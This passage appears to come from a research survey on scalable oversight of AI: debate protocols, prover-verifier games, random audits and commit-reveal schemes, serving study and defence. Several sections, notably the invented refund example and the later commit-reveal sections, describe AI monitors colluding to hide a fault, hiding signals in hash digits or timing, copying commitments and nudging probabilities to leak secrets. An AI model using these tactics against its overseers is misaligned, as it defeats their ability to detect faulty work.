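Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the 2019 team needed substitutes, the first of which was backtracking. If Alice answers a question in a way Bob did not expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about. Alice confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different choices. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has been able to predict every answer it wanted to use, which amounts to a commitment. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back, and in the worst case the game could take exponentially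 long.

The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both debaters write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice's answer depended on later events, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then reads the debate and notes only up to the statement at issue and answers the same question Alice did. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and Bob's team wins if his partner correctly guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. Barnes and her co-authors had not tested this version when they described it. In the simpler version in the December 2020 update, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the questions, which rewards debaters for leaving clear notes.

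Commenters on the account by Barnes and colleagues found several ways to exploit the first team version. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose more than half its debates should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing. A challenge also lets Bob's partner read the whole debate, which Alice's partner is not allowed to do. Limiting each debate to one challenge would let a dishonest team use up that challenge early.

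One commenter suggested asking Alice and her partner the same yes-or-no question and letting Bob win outright if their answers differ. Another replied that the partners could agree in advance to say yes to everything. Separate questioning misses whatever the partners have agreed on beforehand, but randomly reversing the wording of the question for one of them might defeat this particular plan, unless they could tell which wording was the original. Bob could also abuse the rule by asking something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree.

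Only theory and these informal human trials support cross-examination so far. The team tested its rules mainly on its own members and reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but gave no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that questioning saved copies had made the team's debate rules feel much more promising because it enforces a consistent story. She was still not confident that debate would work overall.

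No published experiment appears to have let language-model debaters question earlier copies of each other, although such copies are easy to make by removing later messages from a model's context. The closest work is *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which tests whether a model is consistent with its own explanations. A program extracts facts from the model's explanation of a multiple-choice answer, writes yes-or-no questions about them, and compares the model's replies with what the explanation implies. The test has no opponent or judge, so it measures consistency but not whether consistency helps the correct answer win a debate.

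*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also describes all existing debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in at least some way. One of its open problems is how to add cross-examination to newer protocols without losing their protection against arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

### Evasion, instability and collusion

Barnes and her co-authors expected that some dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination, probably through evasion. For example, a copy of Alice could reply that a question "is framed in the wrong way" and refuse to say yes or no. They answer that Alice then cannot use the claim, because Bob can quote the refusal as soon as she relies on it. This works if the judge can tell evasion from a fair complaint about a bad question, which may be hard on an unfamiliar subject. They also worried that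 Alice could force a draw by using cross-examination to cause delay and confusion. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggests combining cross-examination with tools for examining a model's internal workings. Bob could then inspect an earlier copy of Alice as well as question it, so he would depend less on its answers.

Another worry is that training must teach Alice's copies to give the same answer as each other while staying unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same model. If their answers differ, Bob will quote the contradiction, but if he can predict their answer, he knows which step to attack.

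Barnes and her co-authors illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one model. Teammates must play the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. The researchers think the game has no equilibrium, and a short calculation shows why. If everyone plays at random, teammates match only a third of the time. If one team switches to rock every time, its players always match, and it wins seven games in nine against the other team's random play. The other team can then switch to paper, the first team to scissors, and so on without end.

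Four players who learned separately could settle on random play, because nobody would gain by switching alone. Copies of one model change together when training updates the model, so they may keep cycling through the same strategies. In a debate, the dishonest strategy could then keep shifting and never give way to an honest one.

For coordinated scheming, the most serious gap is that Bob has to want to expose Alice. Under the rules, the judge assumes that one debater is perfectly honest and accepts any claim on which both agree. Barnes and her co-authors defend this as a training rule. They argue that if honesty wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, the best way to win is to be honest, so it does not matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. They admit that training might still suffer, since two dishonest debaters would get no reliable reward for becoming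 slightly more honest. Their defense also assumes that the debaters care only about winning, but two schemers could give the same false answer and never question each other's copies.

The 2023 definition lets the judge question copies too, which removes the need for a willing opponent. Questions that Alice and Bob had not prepared for might produce conflicting answers, as they do with pairs of human liars. But copies of one model may give the same false answer without preparation, because it is the first answer each one generates. And a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not know which questions to ask.

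A debater who wins with accurate answers can also use them to pass on hidden information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the protocol in which Alice states a probability at every step. Her opponent, Bob, cannot challenge tiny errors in her figures because his own estimates are also imprecise. Alice can nudge all her figures up or down depending on the answer to a secret yes-or-no question. Each nudge reveals almost nothing, but the information in the transcript can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while her chance of winning stays nearly the same. Similarly, a debater using ordinary language to show that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. In the paper, the judge receives the hidden information, but an accomplice that read the transcript could receive it too.

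The proposed fix lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single figure. He averages Alice's errors over many recent steps, so random errors largely cancel while a steady nudge remains. Averaging over 100 steps lets him detect nudges about a tenth as large as he could in one step. In the proof, a debater who reports without nudging still wins at least 60% of the time, and one whose nudges are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check a longer stretch of the debate, and Alice can still send information through nudges too small for the average to reveal.

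## Which side commits first, and what the other may then choose

In most of the debates described so far, Alice commits to an argument and Bob then chooses which part of it to attack. People have shared land and food in much the same way since ancient times. In divide and choose, one person cuts a cake into two pieces and the other takes whichever piece they prefer. The cutter gets what is left, so a cutter who does not know the chooser's taste does best to make two pieces that the cutter values equally, and nobody has to measure the cake. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea applies the same idea to seabed mining. A developed country that wants to mine must propose an area large enough for two operations of equal estimated value, and an international authority then picks the part it will reserve for developing countries.

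The method works less well if the cutter can predict the choice. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and the cutter, who likes both, knows that the chooser cares only about vanilla. The cutter can put slightly more than half of the vanilla in one piece and everything else in the other, and the chooser will take the smaller piece. The method also depends on the chooser wanting the better piece, so it won't protect the cake's owner from a cutter and chooser who secretly work together to cheat the owner.

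### Auditing work that can no longer change

An overseer can use the same idea on work that is too long to check in full. Suppose an AI submits a report in 20 parts, 3 of them false, and the overseer has time to check 5. As in the earlier example of a two-part report, an AI that knows in advance what the overseer will check always escapes. If the overseer draws the 5 at random after the AI has submitted the report, the chance that all 3 false parts escape is

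17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 ≈ 0.40.

The overseer would have to check 12 of the 20 parts to push that chance below 5%.

The overseer may draw the numbers early, as long as it keeps them secret until the report is binding. If the AI can still edit the report after learning the numbers, it will correct any of the five selected parts that are false. The AI doesn't have to hand over the text to make the report binding, because publishing a hash of each part works just as well.

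The AI's chance of going undetected depends mostly on the share of parts that are false. If 30 of 200 parts are false, five random checks miss all 30 44% of the time, only slightly more often than in the smaller report. If only one of the 200 is false, they miss it 97.5% of the time. Random audits therefore work well when a lie needs many false statements to support it, but badly when one is enough.

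Using dice to pick an audit's sample helps against coordinated scheming because the AI cannot collude with dice. If the overseer asks another AI to pick the sample, that AI could be an accomplice and pick five parts of the report that it knows to be true. Even without a deal, a copy of the AI that wrote the report might pick numbers that the author could guess, because the same numbers stand out to both.

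### Fixing a rule before the other side fixes an answer

When one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the cutter divides it fairly only because they know the chooser will take the better piece. The chooser's rule comes first, then the cut, then the choice. An audit can follow the same order. The trusted overseer commits to checking five random parts of the report, the untrusted AI commits to its answer by submitting the report, and the overseer then randomly selects which parts to check.

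*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) analyzes how much it matters which side commits first when both sides are neural networks. In a prover-verifier game, a powerful but untrusted prover sends one message about each yes-or-no problem, and a weaker but trusted verifier then answers. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", correctly or not. The aim is a pair in which the prover can convince the verifier whenever "yes" is correct, and no prover can convince it when "yes" is wrong.

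Each side moves by choosing a strategy, a complete rule stored in its network's weights for what to do on every possible problem. The two sides can choose simultaneously, or either can go first. They can learn which problem they face before, between or after these choices, which makes eight orders in all. When one side goes first, Anil and colleagues look for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as it can.

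| Order of events | Is every reliable pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a reliable pair? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose, then see the problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Both see the problem, then choose | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
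| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flooding |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Reliable pairs are equilibria in only three of the eight orders. Of those three, only the two in which the verifier goes first, before anyone sees the problem, also rule out bad equilibria.

The verifier becomes trivial whenever it learns the problem before choosing its strategy. Its best strategy is then "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is correct for that problem. It earns full reward without reading the prover's message, and what it has learned is useless on the next problem.

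Flooding happens when the prover chooses first and the verifier can adapt to that choice. In this game, the prover's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose "yes" is correct half the time. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than *p* = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier be 90% sure of the answer, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, and the average penalty rises to 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages. Anil and colleagues compare this to "flooding the zone", a propaganda tactic that spreads so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

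The coordination problem arises when the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. A verifier that goes first can avoid this problem by adopting a sound test, because the prover will then learn to pass it.

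Precommitment helped a lot in the MNIST debates, but making the untrusted side go first backfires here. The liar in those debates committed to one digit for one image, whereas a prover that goes first commits to its behavior on every problem, and the verifier then trains against that behavior. In the two orders that work, the prover still has to send its message on each problem before the verifier answers. An overseer should therefore settle how it will check answers first, then require the AI to commit to each answer.

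Anil and colleagues also tested the idea on small images, each containing one plus sign that was either red or blue. The verifier had to name the color but could see only part of the image, which the prover chose. They updated the two networks in alternation because computing a true verifier-first equilibrium required too much computation. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the prover almost never succeeded. When the verifier had instead been trained with a prover that always helped it answer correctly, a new prover trained to fool it succeeded every time, perhaps because the verifier had learned to trust whatever a prover told it.

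The verifier-first guarantee has been proven only for provers that never randomize and verifiers that mix a set of fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that it can fail without these restrictions. They propose letting the verifier and prover exchange several messages, which in theory also lets a weak verifier solve much harder problems.

### Training language models to convince a weaker checker

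Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the verifier-first order to language models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, they first trained a small verifier on solutions by provers from earlier rounds, teaching it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger prover against that verifier, with a prompt telling the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

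Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. To check whether this was just a side effect of one model playing both roles, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. Those attacks also became harder. After the first round, none of them beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps, although some still beat a verifier with a thousandth of it until the fourth round.

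Making the verifier larger did not always help, and one the same size as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a copy of a model may be a poor choice to check that model's work, even when the copy honestly tries to find errors.

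Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's work, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible, but it solved about 80% of the problems, compared with 60% for the helpful prover. They call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

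In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the legibility tax by fixing the answer before a second model explains it. They train a solver only to be correct and then freeze it. The second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. With small open models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this difference may arise because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

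Both experiments relied on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew, so the verifier got reliable feedback on its mistakes during training. An overseer who does not know the answers would need another source of correct judgments.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Commitment stops Alice from moving her lie after Bob has chosen where to look, but it does not help if neither of them knows where the flaw in her argument is. Barnes and Christiano called this problem "obfuscated arguments" in their December 2020 update, after finding that cross-examination did not solve it.

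One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and she splits this into two claims: it has none below some number X, and none above X. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the claims is false. But if he could always tell which one to attack, he could factor the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that. Questioning an earlier copy of Alice would not help him, because neither she nor the copy can factor the number either.

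Bob can offer his own proof that the number is not prime. Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, though she cannot say where. The judge then has two long arguments, each of which the opposing debater insists contains a flaw. Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of the number. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

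Alice picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She asserts that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends it with another claim chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has so many false assumptions to draw on that she can support nearly anything, and she never needs to know which of her claims are false.

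Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in a thousand is false, five random checks find it 0.5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

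### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes a way for Bob to avoid having to search for the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then chooses which one to examine further. This resembles a trade in which one person names a price and the other then decides whether to buy or sell, so the first person does best to name a fair price.

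In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected an error in the original proof's definition of a stable argument in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), which sets out the moves as follows. The first two happen once, and the others repeat in every round until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge.

| Move | Already fixed | Still unseen |
|---|---|---|
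| Alice answers the question yes or no | The question and the rule for combining subclaims | Bob's estimate |
| Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes | Alice's answer | Whether Alice will dispute his estimate |
| Alice calls Bob's current estimate too high, about right or too low | Bob's estimate | The subclaims |
| Alice lists the subclaims | Her verdict on Bob's estimate | Bob's probabilities for the subclaims |
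| Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims | The subclaims | Which subclaim Alice will pursue |
| A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into yes or no for the current claim | Bob's probabilities | Which subclaim Alice will pursue |
| Alice picks a subclaim, and its probability becomes Bob's current estimate | Bob's probabilities for all the subclaims | How Alice will divide it further |
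| In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim instead | Bob's last estimate and Alice's verdict on it | The person's judgment |

In that last round, the system also questions Alice without showing her the debate, much as in cross-examination.

Alice earns reward when she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's estimate, and Bob loses the same amount. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and Alice says that is too high. If his probabilities for her subclaims then imply only 0.5, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight of the round. If he instead makes his new probabilities fit the old estimate, the error moves to at least one subclaim. Alice can then challenge the worst estimate and repeat the process until the human judge exposes the error. Later rounds carry more weight, so her final gain is larger than anything she lost in earlier rounds.

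Suppose that Alice obfuscates. She lists ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and nobody knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being the false one. His probabilities correctly imply that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore earns almost nothing, and Bob doesn't need to find the flaw.

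The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion requires every one of them, a dishonest Bob can give the same answer and deny the conclusion by making ten small errors. Honest arguments therefore have to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. An argument that requires all ten subclaims has *ρ* = 10. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is about 4 regardless of the number of studies.

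If the debate lasts *d* rounds before the final judgment, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For a dishonest Alice, Bob can hold the average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training that reaches an equilibrium should therefore lead her to answer correctly on almost all questions. This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

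- Whether the right answer is yes or no, it has a proof that the debaters can break down into steps a person can judge correctly.
- An honest Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim she uses.
- She can find at least one stable way to divide each claim.
- She uses few subclaims per round. The bound on Bob's work grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, and for nine subclaims that factor is already about 134 million.
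- Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice and can do somewhat more computation.

If Alice cannot find a stable argument or does not know the answers to her own subclaims, she tends to lose even when she is right. The protocol can therefore reject true answers, but it should not reward false ones.

The proof requires Alice to choose her strategy first, the same order that led to flooding in the prover-verifier game. The rewards are different here, because an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward whatever Bob does, while that prover gained nothing by informing the verifier. Alice's strategy has to be fixed first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by using hers against her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training with several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. But the construction needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training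 would have to find the good Bob that the proof shows to exist.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it changed much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated was always enough to keep dishonest ones from winning. She considered it harder to accept honest arguments that are long and delicate, which the new protocol still rejects.

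The protocol is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the right answer is no, Alice says yes, and Bob gives every false subclaim a probability of 1. Alice can call each of his estimates about right and lead the judge to a subclaim that happens to be true. The rewards discourage this, because she would earn far more by leading the judge to a false subclaim and calling Bob's estimate too high. But if she values the deception more than the reward, nobody else can expose it, because she alone decides what the judge sees.

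Only one experiment so far has trained language models under these rules. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages, with commercial models in place of the human judge. Bob's estimates hardly improved, staying around 60% accurate, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. In one transcript, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave them all probabilities near 50%.

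Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives do not guarantee that training will find the right behavior. That is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence about this protocol. Alice's behavior barely changed during training, so she had hardly begun to respond to her incentives. Bob was trained to match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims, not to earn the protocol's rewards. The debates were also too short to test obfuscation.

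### Drawing the subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to a design closer to the audit. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob then checks how easily errors in those answers could overturn her conclusion. If they could do so too easily, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to divide that one. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

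Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support some method, and that the majority should decide. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 answers are false, so a random draw from the 66 finds a false one at least about 26% of the time. If she instead says that only 50 papers support it, a single false answer could overturn the majority, and a random draw might find it only 2% of the time. The rule against sensitive arguments stops her from making such a narrow claim.

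Bob measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum is the sensitivity, and it equals the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is *ρ*-stable. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. Bob draws subclaims in proportion to their weights, so if the conclusion is false, he picks a false answer with a probability of at least one divided by the sensitivity.

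If sensitivity never exceeds *ρ*, a false answer to the original question loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds (*d* = 3), that is only 1 in 64, but the debaters can repeat the procedure. After 200 repetitions, which take at most 200 human judgments, the chance of catching a false answer is about 96%, while an honest Alice who knows the answers wins every time. Checking every claim, with 99 subclaims at each step, would take 970,299 judgments.

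These guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. Alice does best to be honest whatever Bob does, and Bob can follow his procedure regardless of her strategy, so it no longer matters which of them chooses a strategy first.

The procedure may also reduce the risk that Alice and Bob collude. Li and colleagues point out that Bob does not need to know which of Alice's answers are false. He only calculates the weights and makes a random draw. For simple rules such as a majority vote, an ordinary program under the overseer's control could do both, leaving Alice no opponent to collude with. This would still require correct human judgments and a draw that Alice cannot predict or influence.

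Debate still cannot handle delicate arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, any protocol that can only ask for human judgments, without knowing how people arrive at them, needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* judgments to keep its error rate below *ε*. When a conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims at every step, *ρ* is 99, and random draws require almost as many judgments as checking everything. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to write such proofs in a form that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

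## Commit-reveal schemes and how agents can still collude

A random audit works only if the AI cannot edit its report after the draw. Simultaneous review requires that neither reviewer can read the other's report before submitting its own. A commit-reveal scheme guarantees both by having all parties submit locked outputs before anyone opens them.

The lock is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can practically work backward from the string to the file, or find two files that share a string. The scheme runs as follows:

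1. Each agent settles on its output, *x*, and draws a long random number, *r*.
2. It joins the two, computes the hash *h*(*x*, *r*) and publishes only the hash.
3. The commit window closes, and the system accepts no more hashes.
4. Each agent publishes *x* and *r*.
5. Anyone can recompute the hash. The output counts only if the result matches the hash from step 2.

The hash is binding because an agent would have to find a second file with the same hash to change *x*. It is hiding as long as *r* stays secret.

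The random number is necessary because short answers are easy to guess. If a monitor publishes the hash of just the word "yes", anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. If the monitor first joins "yes" to a random 256-bit number, a snooper would have to try each answer with about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers. Numerical answers can be easy to guess too. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest in which AI agents forecast real events, giving each probability in hundredths of a percent. A computer could hash all 10,001 possible forecasts almost instantly, so each agent joins a secret 256-bit number to its forecast before hashing.

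In *DAO-Agent*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) hash the outputs of AI trading agents so that none can revise its work after seeing the others', but the hash they describe does not include a random number. A one-word recommendation would therefore be easy to guess, though a long market analysis would still be hard. Two agents that submitted the same word would also publish the same hash, so before any outputs were revealed, each could check that the other had kept to a deal.

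### An illustrative run

In this invented example, two AI workers, W1 and W2, each write a program that handles refunds for a shop. Two AI monitors, M1 and M2, check the programs. Both programs sometimes pay a customer twice, and all four agents would rather hide it.

1. By noon, each worker publishes a hash of its program joined to a random number.
2. At noon, the overseer tosses a coin to assign the monitors. M1 gets W2's program and M2 gets W1's.
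3. The workers open their commitments. The overseer recomputes the hashes and passes each program to its monitor.
4. By three o'clock, each monitor publishes a hash of its verdict, "pass" or "fail", joined to a random number.
5. After three, both monitors open. M1 has written "pass" and M2 has written "fail", with a description of the fault. The overseer looks for the same fault in W2's program, finds it and concludes that M1 missed it or hid it.

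If the overseer had assigned the monitors in the morning, W1 could have learned whether a friendly monitor would check its program before deciding whether to leave the fault in. Locking the verdicts made M2 decide without knowing whether M1 would keep its side of the deal, and M2 did not trust M1 enough to hide the fault. If M2 had hidden it, both faulty programs would have passed, and every hash would still have been valid.

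The overseer could also make the random draw early and commit to the result. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that scores options before a partly random selection. The system commits to a random number before the agent starts scoring and reveals it only at selection. The agent cannot adapt its scores to the number, and an outsider can check that nobody chose the number after the scoring.

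### When to use hashes

A trusted overseer who controls every channel between the agents can run this procedure without cryptography. An ordinary program collects the outputs, stores them where no agent can read or change them, and releases them at the deadline. William George makes the same point in *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design* about Kleros, an online court whose jurors vote through a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep and none can alter alone). A trusted operator could keep a private list of the votes, but Kleros has no such operator, so it needs hashes.

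Rival companies that test one another's models might be in the same position, since whoever collected the results could leak or alter them. Hashes are also useful when someone has to prove the order of events later. An organization that ranks AI models may say that its judges did not know whose answers they were scoring, but outsiders have no way to check. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a system built for this case. An AI judge publishes a hash of its score combined with a random number before it learns which model wrote the answer.

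A published hash proves that an output existed by a certain time, but not what its author had seen by then. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which a company commits to a secret model and then proves that the model performs well on an auditor's data. If the company sees the data before it commits, it can tailor the model to that data. One such model passed every cryptographic check and scored over 99% in the audit, but less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing the model on data independent of it, which an auditor can ensure by drawing the data after the company has committed.

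### Trials with AI evaluators

Pardasani and Singh tested whether AI judges need blinding. Seven models scored answers to 58 questions, once with the author hidden and once with the author named. The largest effects were on politically sensitive questions. On questions about the contest over computer chips, for example, the model GLM 5.1 scored answers by the Indian model Sarvam M seven points higher when the author was named. The evidence is thin, however, because only three of the 36 judge-author pairs compared in the two main categories showed a difference that passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. Pardasani and Singh also ran the commit-reveal software on a test blockchain, which showed that it worked but not that it would stop a judge from cheating. Even with the author hidden, a judge might also recognize a model by its writing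 style.

*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes commit-reveal for groups of evaluators, who may be people or organizations. Each evaluator runs the same benchmark on a language model and locks its score before seeing the others' scores. The system then discards outlying scores and averages the rest. Locking the scores stops evaluators from copying one another, but not from agreeing on a false score beforehand.

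A simulation in the same paper shows that a few colluders can change a ranking. Yang and colleagues started with 100 real scores for one model, which averaged 71.90, and replaced some of them with copies of one inflated score. Replacing 10% raised the average to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46. When they replaced half, the filter kept all 50 inflated scores and only ten of the 50 real ones. The confidence interval also narrowed, which made the average look more precise even though it was less accurate.

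Commit-reveal is already used to deter copying. On Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services, participants called validators are supposed to test and score those services independently. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, some validators copy others' public scores to avoid the work, so the network offers commit-reveal as a fix. Foresight Arena is also live, though its published performance results come from a simulation. No published experiment appears to have compared how often AI agents collude with and without a commit-reveal scheme.

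### Refusing to open, copying and leaks

A locked output is only useful if its author opens it. In the refund example, suppose M2 opens its output first. M1 sees "fail" and can infer that its own "pass" will look like a lie. If M1 then claims to have crashed and never opens its output, it has in effect withdrawn its "pass".

Refusing to open a commitment does more damage when agents use commit-reveal to produce a random number. Suppose that, instead of the overseer flipping a coin, the two workers each commit to 0 or 1, and the monitors are assigned according to whether the numbers match. If W2 opens first, W1 learns the result before anyone else and, if it dislikes the result, can force a restart by refusing to open. Being able to refuse once raises W1's chance of getting the monitor it wants from one-half to three-quarters. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) reduces this risk by adding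 a second layer of commit-reveal that randomizes the order of opening, so that no party can count on being last.

The overseer can also penalize silence, such as by treating an unopened verdict as proof of collusion. Kleros fines jurors who do not open their votes, just as it fines those who never vote. But the fine also falls on jurors who forget, which is one reason Kleros does not use commit-reveal in every court. George wrote that no viable cryptographic method could open a vote automatically without a trusted third party already knowing it. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes a partial solution, in which validators encrypt their scores with a key that depends on a random value an outside service will publish later. Once the service publishes the value, the blockchain opens the scores automatically. The validators do not need to return, but they depend on the service to publish the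 value on time and not leak it early.

Another weakness lets an agent match an accomplice's answer without knowing it. M2 submits a copy of M1's hash as its own. After M1 reveals its verdict and random number, M2 reveals the same ones, and they match the hash. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) prevents this by including the sender's address in the hash input, so a copied commitment fails when anyone else tries to open it. The formulas given for Foresight Arena and for the system by Yang and colleagues leave out the sender, so an agent could copy a rival's entry unless their software rejects duplicates in some other way. More simply, an agent with two accounts can commit to "pass" with one and "fail" with the other, then open whichever suits it. Deposits make extra accounts more expensive but do not rule them out.

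The commitments can also carry messages. M1 and M2 might agree that a hash filed before two o'clock means "pass". M1 could also signal through the hash itself by drawing random numbers until the hash's first digit is even for "pass" or odd for "fail", which takes two attempts on average. Sending ten yes-or-no signals in one hash would take about a thousand attempts, which is trivial for a computer. An overseer can block both channels by collecting the hashes privately and publishing them together when the window closes, but the agents then have to trust the overseer to record them correctly.

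M2 still has no guarantee that such a signal is true, because M1 could send the signal for "pass" after committing to "fail". M1 can convince M2 by opening its commitment to M2 alone.

### How a commitment can help colluders

Pre-revelation means showing another party one's committed output before the opening step in order to collude. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described the problem in a 2015 post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. He was writing about Augur, a betting market whose users vote on what happened and earn money for voting with the majority. If the votes are public, everyone has a reason to wait and see how the others vote. Hashes solve that problem, but they also let a voter prove its vote to an accomplice. The voter privately shares its vote and random number, and the accomplice checks them against the public hash.

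Without the hash, M1 in the refund example could only promise to write "pass", and M2 couldn't be sure that M1 meant it. Once M1 has published its hash and shown M2 the inputs, M2 can check that M1 has committed to "pass". As in the earlier example of two reviewers, M2 then does best to hide the fault too, so M1 no longer needs to trust M2. The scheme was meant to make the monitors move simultaneously, but it lets them reliably move in sequence while their votes stay hidden from the overseer.

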